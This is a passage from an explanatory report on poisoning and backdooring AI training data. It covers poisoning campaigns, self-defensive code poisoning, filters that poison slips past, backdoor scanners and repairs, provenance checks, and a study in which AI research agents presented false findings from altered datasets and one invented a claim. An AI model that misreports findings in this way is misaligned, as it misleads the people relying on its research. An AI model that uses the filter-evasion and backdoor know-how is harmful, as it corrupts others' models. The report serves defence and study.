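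A human reader would recognize the post as a joke because it gave the vice president's age as 205. An AI summary repeated the story anyway, which suggests that AI summaries may also repeat less obvious falsehoods. The group's activism also differs little from marketing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group was doing much the same as companies that tailor their web pages to AI systems. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell this service.

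### Rights holders who poison their own work

Artists and programmers sometimes alter their own work so that models learn badly from it. Nightshade, the best-known tool for images, subtly changes an artist's pictures in ways that are meant to disrupt models trained on them without spoiling the pictures for human viewers.

Code is harder to protect this way because it has to keep working. An earlier tool, CoProtector, left most programs unable to compile, and it deterred training only when the owner poisoned every file. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present FunPoison, which inserts short fragments that run without changing what a program does. They fine-tuned several small code models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 100,000 Java functions. With 10% of the dataset poisoned, the models gained little from the training, and all the altered code still compiled and worked.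 Filters, automatic rewriting and other cleaning methods did not remove the effect.

Xiao and colleagues present this as self-defence. Licences don't physically stop anyone from training on code, and legal action is often slow, expensive or ineffective. They treat the developer who trains without permission as the attacker, and say the owner can give paying or authorised users a clean copy. The harm is also limited, because the aim is to keep the code from improving the developer's model, not to plant a hidden behaviour in it.

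The objection is that the owner can't control who gets the poisoned copy. People copy public code into other projects and datasets, often without its history, so a university or small company could train on poisoned code in good faith and not know why its model performs badly. People who later use that model would be harmed too. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes "a huge risk of collateral damage" in the wider movement.

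Self-defence is a stronger argument for FunPoison than for Poison Fountain, which is meant to damage AI systems whether or not their developers took anyone's work. The argument would be stronger still if owners labelled their poisoned files, since a developer acting in good faith could then avoid them. Owners may get less protection than they expect, because the experiments poisoned a tenth of a fine-tuning dataset, while one programmer's files would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

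### Telling training from retrieval

When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, the remedy depends on whether the claim came from training or from a search. Three checks can usually narrow down the cause. It helps to first save the answer, its sources and the date, because companies often correct publicised mistakes.

1. Repeat the question with search off. Use a new conversation each time and ask several times, since answers vary. GDI asked Mistral Large the same question about a captured village eight times and got everything from a flat "yes" to a statement that no evidence existed. Also ask about a similar claim that you have made up. If the model accepts that one too, it may just be agreeing with the question.
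2. Compare models with different training cut-offs, the dates on which their training data ends. A model can't have learned a claim that nobody had published by then. If one developer's older model doesn't know the claim and its newer model repeats it without search, training is the likely source. Published cut-offs may not cover data added in post-training.
3. Look for the claim in open corpora such as CulturaX or FineWeb, using distinctive wording. A match shows that the text can get through at least one developer's filters. If the wording is unusual enough, give the model the first half of a sentence and see whether it completes the rest, as Waight and colleagues did, with ordinary sentences for comparison.

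Each check has a weakness. Turning search off may not be possible in a consumer product. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so an answer without citations may still have involved a search. Finding nothing in an open corpus is weak evidence about what a company's private corpus contains. The first two checks are therefore more informative than the third for most commercial chatbots.

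The DuckDuckGo incident shows how to apply the checks when some are no longer possible. AdNews wrote that the company's language model "absorbed" the rabies story, which sounds as if the model was trained on it. The first check can no longer be run because the answer has been corrected, but the dates almost rule out training. The post claimed that Trump had died on 7 June 2026, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false summary on 25 June. Eighteen days is far too short for a developer to collect the post, train a model and release it.

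DuckDuckGo also relies on other companies' models. Dellinger's list includes Mistral Small 3 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which both came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed, so the summary almost certainly came from retrieval. Dellinger attributes part of the error to the AI combining its sources badly. Searching open corpora would only help to show whether future models might learn the story.

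The same reasoning applies to an experiment that Schneier describes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist published a false article about his talent for eating hot dogs, and chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite Schneier's title, that speed suggests the chatbots retrieved the article rather than learned it in training.

### Whether anyone has backdoored a deployed model

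None of the studies and news reports above, and none of the four main cases in Hershkovitz's review of real-world poisoning, describes a deployed model with a backdoor that came from public pretraining data. The first case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went wrong in 2016 because users manipulated it in live conversation. The second, on Wikipedia and LAION, is research by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison any data that other people used. The third is Pravda, which spreads propaganda and has no known trigger. The fourth is a study of how altered data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

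This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Nobody would notice one without the trigger, and an attacker has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders can't search most commercial training data. A developer who found a backdoor might fix it without telling anyone, unless a rule required disclosure. Even a victim might mistake its effects for an ordinary bug.

The lack of reported attacks is equally poor evidence that attacks are well hidden. Perhaps nobody has succeeded, or most attackers have preferred to target web search, which gives quicker results.

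The lack of reports is more informative about attacks that ordinary users would notice. For example, if Poison Fountain had badly damaged a leading model's coding ability, programmers would probably have complained and the developer's tests should have shown it. But a backdoor that affects one company's file paths could go unnoticed for years.

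## Screening data before training and testing the model after it

Developers can screen data for poison before training and test the model for its effects afterwards. Filtering can save the cost of a ruined training run, but common filters are designed to catch bad writing, and poison can be well written. In laboratory experiments, tests on trained models have found many backdoors, mostly simple ones in small models, but removing backdoors has proved harder than finding them.

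### What data filters look for

The first screening step is usually a quality filter, which removes badly written pages. A short, polite comment barely changes how a page reads, so planted comments passed Olmo 3's filters almost as often as real ones.

Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not affect the survival of planted comments. This is probably because each comment sits below a different article, so no two documents match. Removing passages that repeat across documents might catch a comment that an attacker pasted everywhere, but the attacker could have a language model reword it each time.

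Anomaly detection looks for items that differ from the rest. One common method measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, because a trigger made of random characters raises it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this method on poisoned benchmark questions that read naturally. The researchers scored each question with GPT-2, an old and small language model, and set the filter to flag 5% of clean questions.

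| Dataset | Median perplexity of clean items | Median perplexity of poisoned items | Poisoned items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment (tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that sound harmful) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

One filter looked for less fluent questions, but the poisoned questions were more fluent than the clean ones, so it caught fewer of them than flagging 5% of items at random would have. A second filter, which looked for examples that a model found hard to learn, ranked nearly all the poisoned examples as easier than the clean data.

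A developer could reverse these filters and discard the most predictable text. That would have worked well on the tweets, but the developer would need to know in advance that the poison was unusually fluent. An attacker could respond by writing text of average fluency, which neither version of the filter would catch.

Finally, a developer can have another language model read each item and judge whether it belongs in the training set. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model as judge, along with three anomaly detectors, on a fine-tuning dataset in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. The judge considered whether each example suited the task, answered the question, and respected safety and privacy. Most of the configurations tested detected none of the poisoned examples.

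Using a model to review training data should work best when the poison contains something objectionable, such as instructions for a crime. A comment that recommends a water filter contains nothing objectionable. Draganov and colleagues found that a reviewing model and word-frequency checks stopped attacks that were more conventional, but one kind of poison got past all 11 data-level defences they tested. They therefore advise developers to audit the trained model as well.

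### How rare poison defeats an accurate filter

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones.

Poison flagged: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

Clean documents flagged: 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

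Share of flagged documents that are poison: 248 ÷ 1,000,248 ≈ 0.025%

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poison. At a minute per document, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them all. The number of flags wouldn't reveal an attack either. A clean corpus would also produce about a million, and that total would typically vary by about a thousand by chance, so nobody would notice an extra 248.

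However, the developer could discard everything the filter flagged without working out which documents are poison. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three poison documents, far below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. This hypothetical filter would therefore be excellent for cleaning the corpus, even though it would be useless as an alarm.

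The 99% catch rate is the weak point of the example. With the rates from the exam questions above, the developer would discard 50 million clean documents and catch seven of the 250 poisoned ones. A catch rate measured on known attacks is also a poor guide to how well the filter would catch an attacker who tests new text against it before posting.

Screening is easier in post-training, where datasets are smaller and an attacker needs to poison a larger share of them. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, the hypothetical filter flags 99 of them and about ten clean ones, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

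### A guarantee from voting

Partition aggregation limits the effect of poisoned data without having to detect it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each and letting the models vote. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains, a hash function assigns each item to a part using only the item's own content. A planted item therefore enters only one part and can change only one model's vote.

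Suppose 1,000 models classify an image. The leading answer gets 700 votes, the runner-up gets 200, and the other 100 votes are spread among other answers. An attacker does best by switching votes from the leader to the runner-up, because each switch narrows the gap by two.

Poisoned items needed to close the gap: (700 − 200) ÷ 2 = 250

With 249 planted items, the original answer still wins 451 votes to 449. With 250, the vote can be tied at 450 each, and the tie-breaking rule decides. The guarantee holds whatever the planted items contain, but it covers only the effect of poison, so all the models could still agree on a wrong answer. Altering an existing item can change two votes, because the item may move from one part to another.

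Levine and Feizi's results depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 planted images. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine. Splitting the data into more parts means an attacker must change more votes, but it leaves each model less data to learn from. A model can learn to read digits from few examples but needs many more to classify photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is right and the separate models learn as efficiently as possible, no defence could improve on this approach by more than a constant factor.

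Large language models need too much data for this to work well. Dividing Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens among 1,000 models would leave each with 23.8 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with about 1.2 billion parameters. The developer would get 1,000 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run all of them to answer each question.

Voting also requires a short list of possible answers. If a thousand models were asked to write a letter, each would write a different one. They could vote on one token at a time, but many tokens may be reasonable at any point, so the votes would be scattered and the winning margins small.

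The method suits a narrow classifier, such as one that sorts spam from ordinary email, as long as the developer trains every voting model from scratch. If all 1,000 start from the same pretrained model, poison in that model could affect every vote, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Testing how the model behaves

The tests available after training depend on what the tester can access. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that some methods need the training examples and others need the model's weights, but guardrails that check an agent's actions as it works need neither. A customer who can only send questions to a model over the internet can use only guardrails and tests of behaviour.

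Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test for backdoors. The poisoned agents trained by Hu and colleagues scored normally, and Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *ToxScreen* for about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. These models' average scores on four benchmarks were within about 2.5% of those of clean models given the same fine-tuning.

One of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, did show a difference. It tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and scores moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, and backdoors that made the model negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But a tester can only see a shift by comparing the model with a clean version, which their scenario assumes the tester doesn't have.

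Testers can also question a model at length. Draganov and colleagues had another model interrogate the poisoned models over several turns, asked them directly about their favourite things, and gave them sentence openings to complete. These audits sometimes revealed that someone had tampered with the model, but they worked less well when the hidden preference needed a trigger. Behavioural tests are therefore better suited to propaganda, which affects ordinary answers, than to backdoors.

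### Six years of TrojAI

The largest body of evidence on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results ("Trojan" here means a backdoor). In each round, research teams used sample models to build a detector, and NIST then ran it on models the teams had never seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, language tools, malware detectors, game-playing agents and, near the end, large language models.

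The programme's main metric was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because ROC-AUC measures only ranking, a buyer can't tell from it alone how many false alarms to expect at a particular cut-off.

Weight analysis, one of the two approaches that did best, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and one team's version scored 0.99 in two malware rounds and a game-playing round, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. It became less effective as models grew, because a backdoor's effect is spread over more parameters and changes each one less.

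Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious response to the input that causes it. It takes far more computation but handled larger models better. The best trigger-inversion score was at least 0.91 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list results.

Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in a language-model round. One of them used BAIT, a scanner that tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of an attacker's response and checks whether the rest follows with near certainty. This method can find a backdoor with one fixed response, but it is poorly suited to backdoors whose responses vary. The 12 contest models that BAIT's developers describe were also very similar, since all were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 with random sentences as triggers and responses.

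That explains how Reese and colleagues can report a perfect score and still call large language models a "security crisis". They argue that older detection methods don't work when there are so many possible inputs, or when the trigger is an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme didn't test models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The detectors' performance also depended heavily on how the tested models had been trained. Several that did well in one image round did badly in the next, and changes in learning rate or training time could make them less reliable. The detectors also flagged some clean models, because these sometimes learn shortcuts that look like backdoors. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut without poisoning any data.

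### Scanning language models for triggers

The simplest search tries candidate triggers one at a time. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

In this search, the trigger was on the list and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. A real investigator would have neither advantage. Exhaustive search is also infeasible for longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases.

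Methods that improve a candidate trigger step by step avoid trying every phrase, but the three that Hughes and colleagues tested never found the planted trigger. The methods instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. In one Llama model, the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts. Finding a string that produces harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, although a model that is so easy to mislead probably shouldn't be deployed anyway.

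*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a better scanner, developed at Microsoft. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data, and it has four steps.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings. Models often respond with memorised training examples, and backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially well.
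2. Find fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and look for three effects of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

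The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had a backdoor producing a fixed hostile sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares it with two other methods on four of the model families, using measurements by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
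| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT scored lower here after its perfect result in TrojAI, another sign that success on one set of models may not carry over to the next. The same caution applies to Microsoft's scanner, because 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

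Small error rates matter when a company scans a whole model hub. Suppose ten of 10,000 models have backdoors. A scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would find about nine backdoors and raise about 100 false alarms. A company could feasibly investigate that many, unlike the million flagged documents in the data-filtering example.

The scanner also found five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. This test was harder because the code differed each time. For the last step, however, the researchers used a tool that counts security flaws, so they had to know what kind of harm to measure.

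According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the backdoor's response is fixed. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. More importantly for public data, the researchers assumed that attackers added the backdoors through fine-tuning. A model may be much less likely to reproduce 250 documents it saw among billions during pretraining.

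Triggers based on a topic are also a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This was a simpler version of the scanner's first step, so the full scanner might do better. But its later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the samples.

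### Looking inside the model

Some methods examine a model's parameters or internal activity directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a detector that compares the changes fine-tuning made to a suspect model with those in clean models. The detector found every backdoor in the study, across three families of small models.

At first, the detector also flagged two clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After they adjusted for the overall size of the changes, the detector flagged neither clean model and missed no backdoors in that test. But its margin for error was smaller on Qwen models than on the family used to develop it, and the Qwen cut-off was based on a single clean model.

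A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It can run after deployment and raise an alarm when the trigger appears, so nobody has to guess the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises research in which probes detected that a model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, though the researchers had built those models for the purpose. The review also warns that a probe may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

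Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture by breaking a model's internal activity into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. A defender could therefore disable a feature that reliably detects the trigger and still leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them.

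An investigator who doesn't know the trigger may still know which behaviour to worry about. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a backdoored action to the circumstances that cause it, such as a certain year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Continued training on clean data is the easiest way to try to remove a backdoor, since most developers do some anyway. It almost erased some of the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Hu and colleagues' agents still had a working backdoor afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether training has removed the backdoor or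 only made it harder to find.

Unlearning tries to remove the unwanted behaviour itself. If the developer knows the trigger, they can train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. For unknown triggers, Reese and colleagues describe a method called selective amnesia. It trains a classifier on random labels until the classifier can no longer do its task and the backdoor is gone, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset. They report that it outperformed rival methods on image and language tasks. A developer probably couldn't do this with a general-purpose chatbot, because a small dataset is unlikely to restore abilities learned from trillions of tokens.

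TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of the model's ability kept

If a repair cuts attack success from 80% to 20% and keeps 90% of the model's ability, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. For image classifiers, one method that corrected the model's internal activity as it ran scored at least 0.94. Language models were much harder to repair. In the table, ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

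| Entry in the language-model repair round | Attack success afterwards | MMLU score afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair (estimate) | About 80% | About 59% | About 0.43 |
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Lowest remaining attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The top row is calculated from the other entries. Their averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, and a clean model counts as fully repaired if it keeps its ability. Doing nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43, only about 0.09 below the winning score of 0.52. The entry that weakened the backdoors most also left the models no better than guessing on the exam.

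Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to try to remove a backdoor, involves a similar trade-off. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their models. For backdoors that switched off refusals, average attack success fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their MMLU score. For backdoors that made answers negative, attack success fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. When they pruned 90%, attack success on the negative-answer backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, and MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing.

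*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives another encouraging example, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches the model to behave properly anyway. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

The most reliable repair is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before it was trained on any poison, and train again from there on cleaned data. How much training must be repeated depends on when the poison first appeared. If 250 poison documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will appear, on average, about 0.4% of the way through. In Olmo 3's 47-day training run, that is less than five hours after the start, so the developer would have to repeat almost the entire run.

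A developer might restart from a later checkpoint, saved before the model had seen enough poison to learn the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to teach it. With 250 in the corpus, a model reaches the hundredth about 40% of the way through training, so restarting there would save up to 19 of the 47 days. This is riskier because the model would keep whatever it had learned from the first 100 poisoned documents, and any poison the developer failed to remove would add to it.

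Returning to a checkpoint from before the poisoning requires much less retraining if the poison entered during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, because the developer can discard the fine-tuning and start again from the pretrained model. In either case, the developer must have kept the checkpoints, know which data the model saw before each one, and be able to identify the poison well enough to exclude it when retraining.

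## Checking the provenance of training data

To restart training from a clean checkpoint, a developer needs good provenance records, which show where the data came from, who handled it and whether anyone changed it. Checking provenance can keep out poison that no filter would recognise, because the check doesn't depend on what the data contains. For the same reason, the check can show only who vouched for the data and that it hasn't changed since, not that it was harmless to begin with.

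### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a dataset maintainer saves the gardening blog post twice, once before the filter manufacturer plants its comment and once after. The maintainer hashes each file and signs both hashes with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the maintainer signed the hashes, then recompute the hashes to check that the files haven't changed.

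Both files pass the check, which compares each file with what the maintainer signed. A file fails if anyone later changes even one letter, so deleting the planted comment would make the poisoned file fail.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar real-world attack on VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. Attackers used a popular virus-sharing platform to submit many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, so that the service would misclassify it. Hashes and signatures wouldn't have helped, because the service received exactly what the attackers sent.

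### Which routes each check closes

A manifest is a list of the files in a dataset, with a hash for each one.

| Check | What it does | Route it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes distributed with a dataset | Let a developer discard files that have changed | Lapsed domains in a list of links | Anything planted before the maintainer computed the hashes |
| Signed manifest | Ties the list of hashes to the holder of a key | Tampering with a dataset on a hub, including through a re-registered account name | Dishonest contributors and stolen keys |
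| Repeated crawls | Fetch the same pages again and flag changes | Lapsed domains, and comments that site owners soon delete | Comments and pages that nobody removes |
| Randomised or delayed snapshots | Hide the copying time, or give volunteers longer to undo bad edits | Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot | Lasting Wikipedia edits and all other sites |
| Content credentials | Attach a signed history to an image or other file | Swapped images, if the developer insists on a known signer | Dishonest signers, and ordinary web text without credentials |
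| Dataset documentation | Describes sources and processing | None by itself | Every route, though it helps to trace poison later |
| Proof of training data | Shows that a particular dataset produced a model | A developer's undisclosed use of other data | Poison already in that dataset |

The manifest needs a signature because an attacker who can replace the files may also be able to replace an unsigned list of hashes. A signature doesn't stop a dishonest maintainer from giving different developers different manifests, each validly signed. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of manifests, similar to the one used to detect fraudulent website certificates, so that developers can check that they all received the same manifest.

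### The cost of strict hash checking

A strict hash check also discards files that changed for harmless reasons. Website owners often crop, resize or re-encode their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the images that the CC-3M dataset linked to in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

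| Images in CC-3M | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A developer who enforced the hashes in 2023 would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Probably few, if any, were poisoned, since the team's search for hijacked domains found only a speculator's advertisement.

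The loss should be much smaller for a developer who downloads a dataset soon after its release. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would also save many images, but an attacker can design an image to fool it. Carlini and colleagues say the simplest defence would be to distribute the images themselves, but they consider this unrealistic for now.

The date of the hashes matters too. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, which for CC-3M was about five years after its release. A maintainer who has not kept the original images can only hash what the addresses return at the time, including any image that someone has already swapped.

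### Repeated crawls and slower snapshots

The NSA advises maintainers of linked datasets to periodically download the files again and remove or review any that have changed. At the rate CC-3M changed, reviewing the altered images would have meant checking about 1,000 a day for five years.

General web crawls are harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare them with, and a page can legitimately change by any amount. A developer could keep only text that appears in two crawls made several weeks apart. That would remove a planted comment that a blog's owner deleted between the crawls, but it would also remove new material and keep planted comments on sites that nobody moderates.

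Carlini and colleagues and the NSA both suggest another approach, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule favours anything widely copied. Stories from the Pravda network and Chinese state media have spread this way, so they might pass this test more easily than an accurate page on an obscure subject.

Wikipedia has volunteers who look for bad edits, so its maintainers have better options. One is to copy articles in random order, which prevents an attacker from predicting when the software will reach a particular article. Carlini and colleagues found that volunteers on the English edition take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random time has about a 10% chance of ending up in the snapshot:

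2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.10

Comparing this figure with the 6.5% chance that the same study estimated for well-timed edits under the old, predictable system can't establish how much random ordering would help. This figure looks worse, but the 6.5% estimate was deliberately conservative, while a minority of long-lasting edits raises the 2.5-hour average (volunteers undo half of all vandalism within five minutes).

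The evidence for delay is clearer. Wikimedia could copy the articles, wait a day, then apply any corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much. Accepting later changes only from trusted editors would prevent an attacker from using the delay to delete good text. Rarely edited articles and smaller language editions would get less protection. Neither method would affect the animal welfare edits described earlier, which nobody wanted to undo.

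### Credentials and documentation

Content credentials are signed metadata that records who made a file and how they edited it. The NSA recommends them for tracking media and other data but also quotes a warning that this metadata alone doesn't show whether the content is true.

SFO Museum's *Asserting claims* (2026) explains that under C2PA, the technical standard for these credentials, a claim can be valid even if its signer isn't trusted. The museum's developer validated claims signed with certificates he had generated himself. An attacker could do the same, so anyone who uses credentials to screen training data needs a list of acceptable signers.

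Documentation describes a whole dataset, including its sources and how its maintainers processed them. The NSA treats missing or altered documentation as a security risk and advises developers to check that it is complete and consistent before training. Documentation can make the damage from poisoned data easier to trace, though it can't block the poison. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", a technique that traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. With good records, the developer can then find everything else that came from the same source, and others can check whether their datasets include the same material.

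### Proving which data trained a model

A buyer may also want evidence that a supplier used the data it describes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* calls any method of providing this evidence a "Proof-of-Training-Data". In one of its techniques, the developer commits to a random seed before training, the number that determines the random choices made during it. This gives the developer less freedom to invent a false account afterwards.

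Developers often want to keep their data and weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer can use one to prove that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, which it fixed beforehand and can't change. They note that existing methods prove the entire training process. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "prohibitively expensive" for models of the size and type used in chatbots.

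In their alternative, which takes less computation, the developer commits to the finished model, an auditor chooses some passages of text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they tested took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. The proof certifies the model's performance on those passages but doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

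*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an authorised dataset with signed metadata, and saves work by not proving every training step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers are beginning to build prototypes for proofs of training. It also covers ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, and auditors can later request calculations about them. An auditor could perhaps use such a system to check whether the dataset contained pages from the Pravda network. But all these methods would accept a dataset with 250 poison documents if the developer had committed to it.

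### How NSA's advice compares with NIST's

The NSA's guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work. In it, the NSA treats poisoning as a supply-chain problem and advises each organisation to check the data it receives and protect it afterwards.

Before accepting a dataset, an organisation should check it for malicious or inaccurate material and sign what it keeps. It should then store the data in a signed database where entries can be added but not overwritten, and whoever revises an item should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the database. An organisation that starts from someone else's model should ask the developer for assurances about its training data and consider requiring formal certification.

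NSA is most cautious about web crawls. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". Very few organisations could properly check billions of pages, and NSA calls filtering on this scale "a best-effort endeavor". It also says foundation model developers should ideally provide test results showing how well their filters work.

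Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean text to a poisoned corpus gives little protection, although training on clean data after the poison can help. These results appear to weaken the NSA's earlier suggestion, from May 2025, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model "forgets" it.

NIST's taxonomy recommends several of the same measures but leaves decisions about acceptable risk to organisations. It describes hash checks on web downloads as "a basic integrity check". It also suggests combining data filtering with cryptographic evidence of where data came from, but warns that these defences may not keep up with more sophisticated attacks. Both documents draw on the study by Carlini and colleagues, so their agreement on hash checks isn't independent support for using them.

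The taxonomy is more useful on what to do if poisoned data gets through. It advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its output can do. For an agent that works in a command line, this could mean blocking downloads from unknown addresses. That would help against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, even if every provenance check missed the poisoned data.

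### Five checks for AI research agents

AI agents that do research often choose and download datasets themselves, so an attacker can influence them without touching their training. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They altered real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They put the altered versions in private repositories that looked public to the agents.

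In 450 runs, the agents presented false findings without any warning 49.6% of the time and flagged a problem 6% of the time. The false descriptions were partly responsible. Some criticised the genuine dataset, and agents sometimes repeated the criticism while accepting the altered version. One agent claimed that the researchers behind the poisoned dataset had registered their study in advance, which wasn't in the description.

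The team then gave the agents five checks to run on each dataset:

1. Look for credible publications that use it.
2. Look at signs of reputation, such as downloads, stars and citations.
3. Calculate simple statistics and look for impossible or suspicious values.
4. Compare it with other datasets on the same subject.
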